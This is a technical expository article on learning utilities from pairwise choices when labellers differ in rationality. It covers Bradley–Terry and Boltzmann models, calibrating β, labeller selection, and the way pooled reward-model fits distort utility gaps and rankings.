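# Learning utilities from pairwise choices when labellers are unequally rational

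## How noisy choices relate to utilities

Learning utilities from pairwise choices means estimating how good each of several options is, using only records of which of two options somebody preferred. Statisticians rate chess players and wines this way, and AI developers use the same approach to train language models. A person reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. From many such marks, the developer fits a reward model, a function that scores answers, and then trains the language model to produce answers with high scores. The person who marks the answers, or the model that stands in for a person, is called the labeller. An answer's utility is the hidden number for how good it is, which machine-learning papers mostly call "reward".

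Some labellers make far more mistakes than others, so a careful specialist and a tired crowd worker can agree entirely about what makes a good answer and still make very different choices. Researchers usually describe this by giving each labeller a rationality, β, which sets how closely the labeller's choices follow the utilities. The exact form of the link between choice and utility determines whether both the utilities and the βs can be recovered from the same choices, without test questions whose answers are already known.

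### From win rates to utility gaps

When a labeller chooses answer A over answer B once, the choice is weak evidence that they prefer A. A hundred such choices give a rate, which also indicates how much better they find one answer than the other. If they choose A 95 times, they presumably find it much better, and if they choose it 55 times, only slightly better. People err more often when two answers are close in utility, so the frequency of errors is a measure of the difference in utility.

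A labeller who never erred would give no such measure. A would win all hundred comparisons whether it was better by a hair or by a mile. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, work out this limit: as rationality grows without bound, each choice shrinks to the bare constraint that the chosen option's utility is at least as high as that of every alternative. The noise is what makes distances measurable, provided that one has a rule connecting the amount of noise to the distance. (Nobody puts the same question to the same labeller a hundred times, of course. In real data the repetition comes from many different pairs whose options have features in common.)

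The standard rule is Boltzmann-rational choice, which takes its name from a distribution in statistical mechanics. The probability of picking an option is proportional to the exponential of β times its utility:

P(choose i) = exp(βu_i) / Σ_k exp(βu_k)

The sum runs over every option on offer. Jeon and colleagues apply the rule to many kinds of human behaviour, including physical corrections to a robot's movement and the decision to switch the robot off. In a comparison the set has just two members, so

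P(i beats j) = exp(βu_i) / (exp(βu_i) + exp(βu_j))

Dividing the top and the bottom by exp(βu_i) leaves 1 / (1 + exp(−β(u_i − u_j))), or

P(i beats j) = σ(β(u_i − u_j))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1 and passes through one half at z = 0. With β fixed at 1 for everybody this is the Bradley–Terry model.

The formula is easiest to handle as log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of a choice divided by the probability of the opposite choice. The odds that i beats j come to exp(β(u_i − u_j)), so the log-odds are simply β(u_i − u_j), rationality times utility gap. Some values:

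| β | Log-odds at a gap of 1 | Better option wins, gap of 1 | Better option wins, gap of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 62% | 73% |
| 1 | 1 | 73% | 88% |
| 3 | 3 | 95% | 99.8% |

A labeller chooses the better option 73% of the time both when β = 1 and the utility gap is 1, and when β = 0.5 and the gap is 2. Because halving β has the same effect as halving the gap, one labeller's choices cannot separate rationality from the scale of the utilities. β can also be negative. At β = −1 and a gap of 1, the labeller chooses the better option only 27% of the time, as would happen if they had misread the instructions and marked the worse answer.

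Data could also contradict the rule. Since log-odds add, odds multiply. Suppose a labeller picks A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time. The odds are about 2.7 in each case, so the odds for A over C must be about 7.4, which is a probability of 88%. If the labeller picks A over C only 70% of the time, no combination of utilities and β will fit. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace this condition to I. J. Good, who derived the model from it in 1955.

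The formula depends only on differences between utilities. Adding 10 to every utility leaves every choice probability unchanged, so no number of choices can fix the zero point. For reward models, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, includes a proof that the utilities can be shifted by a different constant for each prompt without changing any choice probability, because labellers only compare answers to the same prompt. If an answer about cooking scores 4 and an answer about tax law scores 2, the scores therefore do not show that the first answer is better. In practice, statisticians pick a convention, such as making the utilities sum to zero, and interpret only the differences.

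### The same formula from noise in the utilities

A second derivation of the Boltzmann rule assumes that the labeller perceives utilities with noise. In the version in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023), the labeller perceives βu_i + ε_i instead of βu_i, where ε_i is a random disturbance drawn afresh for each option, and picks the option with the larger sum. If the disturbances are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution, the choice probabilities match the Boltzmann rule exactly. The Gumbel distribution is a lopsided bell curve with a long right tail, and a standard Gumbel variable falls below x with probability exp(−exp(−x)).

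The derivation for a pair takes four steps. Write w_i for exp(βu_i). The perceived value of option i falls below x with probability

exp(−exp(−(x − βu_i))) = exp(−w_i exp(−x))

Differentiating with respect to x gives its density, w_i exp(−x) exp(−w_i exp(−x)). Option i wins when its perceived value is some x and the perceived value of j lies below that x. Multiplying the two expressions and adding up over all x gives

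P(i beats j) = ∫ w_i exp(−x) exp(−(w_i + w_j) exp(−x)) dx

The integrand is w_i/(w_i + w_j) times the density of a single Gumbel variable with weight w_i + w_j. A density integrates to 1, so the integral equals w_i/(w_i + w_j). Substituting exp(βu_i) for w_i and exp(βu_j) for w_j gives the pairwise Boltzmann formula again.

In this version, dividing both perceived values by a positive β does not change which is larger, so the labeller is in effect comparing u_i + ε_i/β with u_j + ε_j/β. The spread of the noise is therefore inversely proportional to the labeller's rationality, β. A standard Gumbel variable has a standard deviation of about 1.28, so the noise in each perceived utility has a standard deviation of about 0.43 when β = 3 and about 2.6 when β = 0.5.

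The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed the same mechanism in 1927 with normally distributed noise, which replaces the logistic curve with the cumulative normal curve. Hamilton and colleagues report that the two fitted models are usually very similar, and they describe a 1967 argument about when to expect each. If a sensation is the average of many small stimuli, its noise tends to the normal distribution. If it is the strongest of many small stimuli, its noise tends, for most common kinds of stimulus, to the Gumbel distribution. It is hard to say which applies to someone comparing two paragraphs of text. Machine learning researchers prefer the logistic form more for convenience than because of this argument, since the Boltzmann rule has a closed formula with an easy gradient. The two curves do differ at large utility gaps, where the probability of an error falls much faster under the normal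 curve.

The mathematician Ernst Zermelo published the pairwise formula in 1928 as a way to rate chess players. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, and it is now named after them. In 1959 R. Duncan Luce derived the general rule, for any number of options, from an axiom that does not involve noise. The axiom is that the relative chance of picking i over j should not depend on which other options are available. If it holds, each option's weight can be set to its chance of being picked from the full set, and its chance of being picked from any smaller set is its weight divided by the total weight of that set. With two options, this rule is the Bradley–Terry formula. Choice models built on noisy utilities are called random utility models, and Benavoli and Azzimonti (2026), in *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes*, credit them to the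 economist Daniel McFadden's work in the 1970s.

### Fitting utilities to recorded choices

To estimate utilities, we find the values that make the recorded choices most probable. Suppose A beat B in 73 of 100 comparisons, and let g be the estimated utility gap between A and B, with β set to 1. The log-likelihood is 73 log σ(g) + 27 log σ(−g). Its slope with respect to g is 73 − 100σ(g), which is zero when σ(g) = 0.73, so g = log(73/27), or about 0.99. With many options, the predicted number of wins for each option likewise equals its actual number at the maximum.

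If A had won all hundred comparisons, the estimated utility gap would be infinite. Hamilton and colleagues state that this cannot happen if, however the options are split into two groups, some option in each group has beaten some option in the other. Larger gaps are also harder to measure precisely, because each comparison contributes information in proportion to P(1 − P), which is greatest when the two options are equally likely to win. With 100 comparisons, the standard error of the gap is about 0.23 when A wins 73 of them and about 0.46 when A wins 95.

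Reward models for language models work on the same principle with far more parameters. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual construction. Developers take a pretrained language model, remove its final output layer and attach a part that outputs one number r for a prompt and an answer. They then adjust the parameters to maximise the sum, over all recorded comparisons, of

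log σ(r(chosen answer) − r(rejected answer))

If r is a weighted sum of an answer's features, this is ordinary logistic regression on the differences between the two answers' features. The features also make up for the lack of repeated questions, because what the model learns from one pair carries over to other pairs that differ in similar ways.

That expression has no β. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that omitting β amounts to setting it to 1, and Liu and colleagues add that the standard model therefore treats all labellers as sharing one preference mechanism. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe labellers as interchangeable under this view. This follows from the Bradley–Terry likelihood, which, for a fixed list of options and comparisons, depends only on each option's total number of wins, not on who made each choice.

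Omitting β is harmless when there is only one labeller. Suppose the true utility gap between options A and B is 1 and the labeller's β is 3. A wins about 95 comparisons in 100, and the fit returns a gap of log(95/5), or 2.9. Every other gap is also about three times too large, so the order of the options and the ratios between the gaps stay the same. Two labellers with different βs scale the gaps by different factors, so no single correction can recover the true gaps up to scale.

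Whether the gaps between scores matter depends on how the reward model is used. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun and Shen, 2024) argues that a reward model only needs to rank answers correctly, and that an ordinary classifier can do this as well as a Bradley–Terry model. A correct ranking is enough for a developer who generates sixteen answers and keeps the one with the highest score. But KL-regularised optimisation, the common way of training a language model on a reward model, also depends on the gaps. Developers adjust the language model to raise its expected score minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. The penalty is τ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. The optimal policy multiplies the starting probability of each answer by exp(r/τ), where r is the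 answer's score, and rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. Doubling every gap therefore has the same effect as halving τ. A developer can correct for this by retuning τ if every gap is stretched by the same factor, but not if the factor varies between pairs of answers.

Papers on preference optimisation often use β for the strength of this penalty or for its inverse, neither of which is related to a labeller's reliability. Developers set this β themselves, whereas a labeller's β has to be estimated. Liu and colleagues write τ for the penalty strength, then rename it β when they discuss direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. There, a larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point. Halpern and colleagues use β for 1/τ in their survey, so a larger β lets the model move further away.

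### What each justification assumes

Several quite different arguments lead to the Boltzmann rule, and each comes with its own account of what β is.

In the random-utility account, β reflects perceptual noise. The labeller has stable utilities but perceives them with noise that is independent across options, Gumbel-distributed and equally wide for every option. The equal-width condition is doubtful, because a long technical answer is harder to judge than a short plain one and presumably has wider noise. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) presents random-utility models as an alternative to the Boltzmann rule. This is slightly misleading, since the Gumbel derivation shows that the Boltzmann rule is itself a random-utility model. The alternatives to it are models with other kinds of noise, including noise that is correlated between options.

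The maximum-entropy argument derives the Boltzmann rule without assuming anything about perception. Jeon and colleagues consider a satisficing labeller, who settles for a choice whose expected utility falls short of the best by some slack ε. Many sets of choice probabilities give that expected utility. The principle of maximum entropy selects the most evenly spread of them, on the grounds that any other would assume information that nobody has. Maximising the entropy −Σ p_i log p_i while holding Σ p_i u_i at the best utility minus ε gives log p_i = βu_i + constant, where β is the multiplier on the constraint. This is the Boltzmann rule, and β is lower when ε is larger.

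The argument covers one set of options at a time. If the slack is 0.27 and two options have a utility gap of 1, the labeller picks the worse option 27% of the time, and β is about 1. With a gap of 4, the same slack allows errors under 7% of the time, and β is about 0.66. A labeller therefore has one β across all comparisons only if the slack is an average over the whole run of comparisons and not a tolerance applied to each. Any method that estimates a labeller's rationality relies on that. Hamilton and colleagues note that Luce himself doubted that maximum entropy had much application to choice.

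In the third account, choices are noisy because thinking takes effort. *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* (Ortega and Braun, 2012) models a decision-maker who trades expected utility against the effort of processing information. In this model, a labeller starts from default probabilities d_i and maximises expected utility minus 1/β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from those defaults. The resulting choice probabilities are proportional to d_i exp(βu_i). A higher β means a smaller penalty on deliberation, and with no penalty the labeller always picks the best option. The objective has the same form as the one for training a language model against a reward model, which partly explains why both use the letter β.

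The ordinary Boltzmann rule follows only if the defaults are equal. Otherwise, the log-odds of choosing i over j are β(u_i − u_j) + log(d_i/d_j). For example, if a labeller would pick the first answer on the screen 60% of the time without reading either one, this bias adds about 0.4 to that answer's log-odds. At β = 1, that has the same effect as raising the answer's utility by about 0.4. Changing β cannot correct for the bias, because the bias does not depend on the difference in utility.

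All these derivations give the same formula for a pair, so a good fit to the choices is no evidence for one account over another. A low β might come from blurred perception, low standards or haste. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues raise the more basic objection that people depart from the best choice systematically, for example through framing effects and anchoring, while β can describe only errors that become rarer as the gap in utility widens.

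## Using a rationality level that is known or measured in advance

If a developer already knows each labeller's β, estimating the utilities is almost as easy as in the standard fit. Each recorded choice adds log σ(β(u_chosen − u_rejected)) to the log-likelihood, where β is that of the labeller who made the choice. When utilities are weighted sums of features, the developer can multiply each feature difference by that β and run an ordinary logistic regression.

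β does two jobs here. It sets how strongly an answer moves the estimate, and it tells the developer how much they can expect to learn from putting a particular question to a particular labeller.

A labeller's β determines how much weight their choice gets. Suppose that either A is better than B by 1 or B is better than A by 1. When a labeller picks A, the odds that A is better are multiplied by σ(β)/σ(−β), which equals exp(β). This factor is about 20 for a labeller with β = 3 and about 1.6 for one with β = 0.5, so six choices from labellers with β = 0.5 cancel one opposing choice from a labeller with β = 3. A choice from a labeller with β = 0 has no effect, and a choice from one with a negative β counts in favour of the option they rejected.

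### Measuring β by giving people a goal

One way to measure β is to tell people what to want and then see how well they pursue it. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards from Multiple Feedback Types* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) does this with routes across a 10-by-10 grid of coloured tiles. A reward function assigns a value to each of the four colours, and a route's utility is the total value it collects. The researchers know the utility of every route because they set the reward function, which they also show to the person.

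The study covers three kinds of feedback. In a comparison, the person picks the better of two routes. In a demonstration, they steer a route themselves. In an "e-stop", they choose the point at which a robot following a planned route should halt. The Boltzmann rule applies to all three, with a different set of options in each.

Because the utilities are known, only β has to be estimated, and Ghosal and colleagues choose the value that makes the person's answers most probable. If the two routes in every comparison differ in utility by 1, the estimate for a person who picks the better route 16 times out of 20 is log(16/4), or about 1.4. The researchers then keep this β fixed while they infer an unknown reward function. This works only if utilities have the same scale in both phases, so they require the squares of the four colour values to sum to 1.

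Each simulated person answered 5 queries under each of 4 randomly chosen calibration reward functions, then 5 under an unknown one. The researchers applied Bayes' rule to a grid of 1,000 candidate reward functions, averaged the candidates weighted by probability, and found the best behaviour under that average. They scored this behaviour by regret, the share of the possible improvement over random behaviour that it fails to achieve under the true reward function.

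They compared inference using the fitted β, a default of β = 1 and the true β. When the true β was well below 1, the fitted value gave much lower regret than the default for all three kinds of feedback, and its results almost coincided with those for the true β. When the true β was above 1, the default did about as well as the others. (These simulated people followed the Boltzmann rule exactly; fitting β was less reliable for simulated people with systematic biases.)

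Even with ideally chosen utility gaps, an estimate of β from 20 comparisons has a standard error of about a third of β. Ghosal and colleagues report mean fitting errors of 0.05 to 0.06, but not the values of β at which they occurred, so the relative size of these errors is hard to judge. The fitted β performed almost as well as the true one, which suggests that a rough value is enough for this task.

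### Why overestimating β does more harm

The default rationality level of 1 hurt learning when it was too high for the labeller, but did little damage when it was too low. Ghosal and colleagues offer three propositions to explain this.

Their first proposition is that if the person never errs, the true reward function is a maximum-likelihood estimate whatever β one assumes. This is too strong. Suppose two routes differ in reward by 0.1 under the true reward function and by 1 under another candidate that ranks them the same way. An error-free person picks the better route. With an assumed β of 1, that choice has a probability of 52% under the true function and 73% under the other, so the other fits better. The proof conflates maximising over routes with maximising over reward functions. A weaker version holds if the scale of the utilities is fixed and the comparisons cover all directions evenly.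 The estimate then converges to the true reward function as comparisons accumulate, for any positive β.

The second proposition is that assuming a higher β makes the inference more confident. As β approaches infinity, a single answer rules out every candidate utility function under which the chosen option was not the best.

Under the true reward function, the probability that a person picks an option worse than the best one by ℓ is at most exp(−βℓ), where β is the assumed rationality level. For a comparison with a gap of 2, the probability of picking the worse option is 27% if β is 0.5 and about 1 in 22,000 if β is 5. In the second case, almost any reward function that makes the slip look like a correct choice will fit better than the true one. With only five answers, one slip at β = 5 is enough to rule out the true reward function.

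An assumed β that is too low gives the answers too little weight. The average over candidates stays closer to the starting point, but it usually moves in the right direction, and the best route under it is often the true best route. Ghosal and colleagues therefore advise erring on the low side.

That advice suits someone who wants good behaviour more than someone who wants accurate utilities. When Ghosal and colleagues scored the inferred colour values by squared error instead of regret, underestimating β made the results worse. It also hurt the results when they let the program choose which kind of feedback to request. In one simulation, the true β was 10 for comparisons, 1 for e-stops and 0.1 for demonstrations, but the default was 1 for all of them. The default undervalued the comparisons, and using the right βs to select queries mattered a good deal. In another simulation, the default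 of 10 was too high for every kind of feedback, and the β used to interpret the answers mattered more than the β used to select queries.

The same paper includes a study with 7 people, who each gave 5 demonstrations and 5 comparisons under each of 5 reward functions. The researchers fitted β on four of the functions and tested the inference on the fifth, rotating through all five, which gave 35 trials. They deliberately made demonstrations hard by running the interface at six steps a second and having the marker keep sliding if the person pressed nothing. Fitting β improved on the default for demonstrations (p = 0.02) and when the program could choose between demonstrations and comparisons (p = 0.0001). It made no significant difference for comparisons alone (p = 0.34), because people answered them almost perfectly.

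These p-values are probably too small, since five trials from one person are not independent. The result for comparisons is also weak evidence about labellers who judge text, because participants had unlimited time and saw how many steps each route spent on each colour, so they could have found the better route by arithmetic. The evidence in this paper that calibration helps with pairwise choices by people who often err comes from simulation.

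### When a less rational labeller tells more

Even if a developer knows every labeller's rationality level, β, the most rational labeller may not be the best one to ask. The size of the gap between two utilities can only be estimated from labellers' errors, and a highly rational labeller may make too few.

Write Δ for the utility gap. The Fisher information in one answer measures how precisely it pins down Δ: after n answers, the standard error is about 1/√(n × information). To find it, take the slope of the log-likelihood with respect to Δ. The slope is β(1 − σ(βΔ)) when the labeller picks the better option and −βσ(βΔ) when they pick the worse one. The information is the variance of this slope:

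I(Δ) = β² σ(βΔ)(1 − σ(βΔ))

The information a choice gives about the utility gap Δ is β²σ(1 − σ), where σ is the probability that the labeller picks the better option. A higher β raises β² but lowers σ(1 − σ), which shrinks towards zero as errors become rare. For a fixed gap, the information is highest when βΔ · tanh(βΔ/2) = 2. This happens near βΔ = 2.4, where the labeller picks the better option about 92% of the time.

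| β | Better option wins, gap of 2 | Information, gap of 2 | Information, gap of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.049 | 0.06 |
| 1.2 | 92% | 0.110 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.071 | 0.79 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.005 | 1.68 |

Measuring a gap of 2 with a standard error of 0.5 takes about 36 answers from a labeller with β = 1.2 and about 750 from one with β = 4. For a gap of 0.5, fewer answers are needed from the labeller with β = 4, because even that labeller then errs 12% of the time. If the developer only needs to know which option is better, the most rational labeller is always the best choice.

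*Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that uses this effect to choose which labeller to ask. It assumes that every labeller's β is known and constant. For each randomly drawn pair of options, the method calculates the expected error in its estimate after an answer from each labeller, and asks the labeller whose answer would make that error smallest. In a test on simulated restaurant recommendations with 21 labellers, whose βs were evenly spaced from 0 to 4, the method learned the utilities more accurately over 100 questions than always asking the most rational labeller, asking one at random, or always asking a labeller with β = 1.

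The β of the most informative labeller fell as the answers came in. At the start, there was little information about which restaurant in a pair was better, and a highly rational labeller could settle that quickly. Later, the order was mostly known, and only fallible labellers could provide more information about how much better one restaurant was.

However, the simulation probably overstates how informative the less rational labellers are. The weights ran from −10 to 10 and two of the three features from 1 to 10, so two random restaurants typically differ in utility by about 30. With that gap, even a labeller with β = 0.2, the lowest value above zero, picks the better one 99.8% of the time. Comparisons of language-model answers are much closer. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) cites disagreement rates of 23% to 37% among annotators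 and researchers in three well-known projects. If two equally rational labellers disagree that often purely through noise, βΔ is between 1.1 and 1.9 for a typical pair. That is below the peak at 2.4, so the more rational labeller would still be more informative for most such pairs.

### Choosing labellers and questions together

Labellers also differ in price. Freedman and colleagues describe a program that decides at each step whether to act on its current estimates or pay a labeller of its choice for an answer. In their main example, the program recommends conferences to a student and can ask three professors, with βs of 0, 0.01 and 50, which types of paper are relevant. The program earned more than versions that asked questions for a fixed period and then stopped, and choosing the professor worked much better than getting one at random.

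The professor with β = 0.01 can in principle sometimes be more informative than the one with β = 50, as they suggest. But measuring a utility gap with a standard error of 1 would take about 40,000 answers from the β = 0.01 professor, and each run lasted 1,000 steps. The fixed-period versions consulted only this professor, which put them at a severe disadvantage. Most of the gain from choosing professors probably came from avoiding the two whose answers were close to random.

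Since the best labeller depends on the gap, it makes sense to choose the question and the labeller at the same time. Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, do so with a D-optimal design, a statistical method that selects observations to make the region of plausible parameter values as small as possible. Let z be the difference between the features of the two answers and H the information matrix for the data gathered so far. The method then amounts to picking the question and labeller with the highest value of

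β² σ(βΔ)(1 − σ(βΔ)) × zᵀH⁻¹z

where Δ is the current estimate of the gap. The part before the multiplication sign is the information from the table above. The part after it is large when earlier answers have revealed little about the features in which the two options differ. Liu and colleagues prove that with enough data this joint choice is at least as precise, by the D-optimal measure, as choosing only the questions or only the labellers.

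They also prove that the most rational labeller is not necessarily the most informative, and conclude that developers should not rely on lawyers alone to judge answers to legal questions. The theorem supports a narrower conclusion, because it assumes that lawyers and laypeople have the same utilities and differ only in how noisily they follow them. Under that assumption, laypeople contribute errors that reveal the size of the gap in utility between two answers. The theorem does not show that they would notice something the lawyers miss.

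The advantage of fallible labellers also disappears if errors do not depend on the utility gap. In *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2025) give each trainer a consistency level C, the probability of correctly judging whether an action was right. C is the same for easy and hard cases, so each of a trainer's answers has a weight of log(C/(1 − C)). Among trainers who are right more than half the time, those with a higher C always give more informative answers.

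Erskine and colleagues tested the effect of a wrong assumption about reliability in a small game modelled on Pac-Man. They fixed the assumed C at 0.8 while the true value was 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 or 0.2. The program learned poorly whenever the two differed. When the true value is 0.2, assuming 0.8 gives each answer the right weight but the wrong sign. Estimating C during training worked well at all four levels, but fixing it at 0.8 did better when that was the true value.

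They then asked a simulated crowd of four trainers, with C between 0.3 and 0.9, only about the actions whose merit was most uncertain. In a simulator of type 1 diabetes, this kept a virtual adult's blood glucose in the target range 89% of the time, against 80% when the questions were chosen at random and 61% without feedback. Choosing questions this way made almost no difference in a taxi game with many good routes. In a frozen-lake game, its advantage over random questions was largest on the map with the fewest routes. The experiments involved no people, so they don't show whether real trainers have one stable C.

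### What calibration costs

Calibration data require questions whose utilities are already known. These are easy to find on a grid with posted values but difficult to find for essays or medical advice, where an expert may be sure that one answer is better but unable to say by how much. If the utility gap Δ is unknown, a labeller's choices can only be used to estimate the product βΔ. Freedman and colleagues suggest giving every labeller the same pair, which at least puts their βs on a common scale. In their simulated check, with true values of 0.01 and 1, the mean squared error was 0.061. This corresponds to a typical error of about 0.25, or 25 times the smaller β, although they call the result accurate.

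The test questions must also be hard enough. At a gap of 6, labellers with β = 1 and β = 3 both answer correctly more than 99.7% of the time, so a short test cannot tell them apart. Obvious attention checks can catch people who click at random but are a poor way to measure β for everyone else.

People must also adopt the goal that the researchers give them. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but point to a driving simulator in which a similar calibration worked well. Someone judging answers by an assigned standard they do not share may be more careful than usual, or may drift back to their own. In either case, the fitted β describes how well they follow instructions, which may differ from how closely their ordinary choices follow their own utilities.

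A measured β may also fail to carry over to the real task, because β depends on the scale of the utilities. In a second example, Freedman and colleagues treat Covid-19 tests as labellers and derive each test's β from its sensitivity. They give the most accurate test, RT-PCR, a β of 2.54. When two options differ by 1 in utility, that β implies 93% accuracy, which is believable. But the best and worst symptoms in their simulation differ by 7.5, and at that gap the same β implies about one error in 190 million choices. They seem to have calculated β without dividing by the utility gap.

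β can also change with the subject and the kind of feedback. Liu and colleagues therefore give each labeller a separate β for each category of question, but this multiplies the work. Ghosal and colleagues used 20 calibration answers to interpret 5 useful ones. At that rate, calibrating a hundred labellers on ten topics would take 20,000 answers before anyone had judged a single new pair. Errors in the βs may not fall evenly either: Freedman and colleagues warn that if the estimates are biased along lines of education or cultural background, a program that selects labellers by β will consult some groups too rarely.

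## How treating unequal labellers as equal distorts utilities

Developers rarely measure each labeller's β. They usually train a reward model with a pooled fit, which estimates utilities from all labellers' choices together, as if everyone were equally rational. In *Relatively Rational*, Yamagata, Oberkofler and colleagues (2024) identify this assumption as a source of inaccurate utilities and analyse its effect theoretically. They propose joint estimation, which infers both the utilities and each labeller's rationality from the same choices.

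Collecting more choices does not remove the inaccuracy. To see this, suppose we know the exact choice probabilities, as if every labeller had answered every question an unlimited number of times. Suppose also that all labellers have the same utilities and follow the Boltzmann rule, so the only mistake is assuming that they have equal β.

The pooled fit then depends on the labellers only through the pooled win probability, which *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) defines as the average of the individual labellers' probabilities. If n labellers judge a pair equally often, it is

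P̄(i beats j) = (1/n) Σ_k σ(β_k(u_i − u_j))

### Large gaps shrink more than small ones

Suppose two labellers, one with β = 3 and one with β = 0.2, judge the same pairs equally often. When the true utility gap is 1, the first picks the better option 95.3% of the time and the second 55.0%, for an average of 75.1%. The pooled fit, with β set to 1, estimates the gap as about 1.105, the value that would produce this average. The table gives the results for four pairs that share no options, so that the fit can match every win rate exactly.

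| True gap | Better option wins, β = 3 | Better option wins, β = 0.2 | Pooled | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 81.8% | 52.5% | 67.1% | 0.714 |
| 1 | 95.3% | 55.0% | 75.1% | 1.105 |
| 2 | 99.8% | 59.9% | 79.8% | 1.375 |
| 4 | over 99.9% | 69.0% | 84.5% | 1.696 |

From the first row to the last, the true gap grows by a factor of 8, but the fitted gap grows by a factor of only 2.4. Doubling the true gap from 1 to 2 raises the fitted gap by 24%.

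This happens because the pool averages probabilities, while the Boltzmann model is linear in log-odds. Averaging the two labellers' log-odds would give 1.6 times the true gap in every row, since 1.6 is the mean of their βs, and a constant factor would not distort the utilities. But probabilities cannot exceed 1. When the gap grows from 1 to 2, the careful labeller's log-odds double from 3 to 6, but their probability of choosing the better option rises by only 4.5 percentage points. At large gaps, nearly all the errors come from the careless labeller, so the fitted gap mostly reflects that person's error rate. The fitted gap therefore grows at 1.6 times the rate of the true gap near zero, but at only 0.2 times, the lower of the two βs, when gaps are very large.

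No single labeller would behave like this pool. A labeller with β = 1.1 would match it at a gap of 1, but would need a β of about 0.69 to match it at a gap of 2. *PEBS* (2026) similarly argues that when people use a 0 to 100 scale differently to score answers, pooling their scores fits an average rater who corresponds to no actual person.

### How the worse option can come out ahead

In that example both labellers judged every pair. Real projects often send different material to different labellers, and the fitted utilities can then rank the options in the wrong order.

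Suppose options *a*, *b* and *c* have utilities 1, 0 and 3. One labeller, with β = 2, compares only *a* with *b*, and another, with β = 0.5, compares only *c* with *b*. The first picks *a* with log-odds of 2 × 1 = 2, or 88% of the time. The second picks *c* with log-odds of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, or 82% of the time. With the utility of *b* set to 0, a pooled fit that assumes β = 1 for both labellers estimates utilities of 2 for *a* and 1.5 for *c*.

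The fitted utilities therefore rank a above c, although c is better by 2. They predict that a beats c 62% of the time, but the labeller with β = 2 would choose c over a 98% of the time and the other labeller would do so 73% of the time. The order reverses because the first labeller's β is four times the second's, while the gap the second labeller judges is only three times as large as the gap the first one judges.

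The fitted utilities also reproduce both observed win rates perfectly, so a goodness-of-fit test would show no problem. (Had both labellers judged one pair in common, the difference in β would have shown.)

Reward models can make the same error because answers share features. Suppose that specialists with β = 2 judge pairs that differ only in accuracy, while crowd workers with β = 0.5 judge pairs that differ only in clarity. If a unit of accuracy is truly worth 1 and a unit of clarity 3, the model learns values of 2 and 1.5. It then scores an edit that trades a unit of clarity for a unit of accuracy as an improvement of 0.5, although the edit lowers true utility by 2.

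### When the order survives

If every β is positive, a balanced design keeps the estimated utilities in the true order. Balanced here means that the same mix of labellers judges every pair and that they judge all pairs equally often.

When the same mix of labellers judges every pair, the pooled win probability depends only on the utility gap and rises with it. So if i is better than j, i beats j more than half the time and beats every other option more often than j does. If all pairs are also equally common, i wins more comparisons in total. The fit matches each option's predicted wins to its actual wins, and when pairs are equally common, predicted wins rise with fitted utility, so i gets the higher fitted utility.

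Halpern and colleagues prove a related result without assuming anything about β. If the win probability of every pair is known and each answer can receive any score, the Bradley–Terry model ranks answers by their Borda scores. An answer's Borda score is its average chance of beating a randomly drawn alternative. They caution that this rule is harder to see in practice, because developers have only a sparse sample of comparisons and must fit a function that generalises across prompts.

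Even when the same labellers judge every pair, the fitted utilities can rank options in the wrong order, because a chain of close comparisons produces a larger total fitted gap than one direct comparison across the same distance. Suppose the labellers with β = 3 and β = 0.2 each judge half of the comparisons for every pair, and options A, B, C and D have utilities of 0, 0.5, 1 and 2. The labellers compare only A with B, B with C, and A with D. According to the table, a true gap of 0.5 has a fitted gap of 0.714, so the two steps from A to C put C 1.43 above A. The true gap of 2 between A and D has a fitted gap of only 1.375, so C ranks above D even though D's true utility is twice as high.

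Pooling can also rank options wrongly when every pair is compared equally often, if the labellers differ from pair to pair. Suppose A, B and C have utilities of 2, 1 and 0. A labeller with β = 1 judges B against C, and two labellers with β = 0.1 judge the pairs that include A. A beats B 52% of the time and C 55% of the time, while B beats C 73% of the time. A narrowly beats both B and C, but its average win rate is 54% and B's is 60%, so the pooled fit ranks B first.

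Zhang and Chen (2025), in *Model-free Rank Aggregation in the Presence of Rater Heterogeneity*, found errors of this kind in a larger simulation. They split the items into a better and a worse half. The better item of a pair won 75% to 85% of the time when both came from the same half, but only 65% to 75% when they came from different halves. This could happen if less reliable labellers handled the comparisons between halves. The Bradley–Terry fit put 8.7% of all pairs in the wrong order with 100 items and 5.4% with 500.

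Some of that error is sampling noise, but some would remain with unlimited data. The best item in the worse half wins about 80% of its comparisons within its own half and 30% of those against the better half, for an average of 55%. The worst item in the better half wins 20% within its own half and 70% against the worse half, for an average of 45%, so it ranks lower. If all pairs are equally common, one pair in 36, or 2.8%, stays in the wrong order however many comparisons there are.

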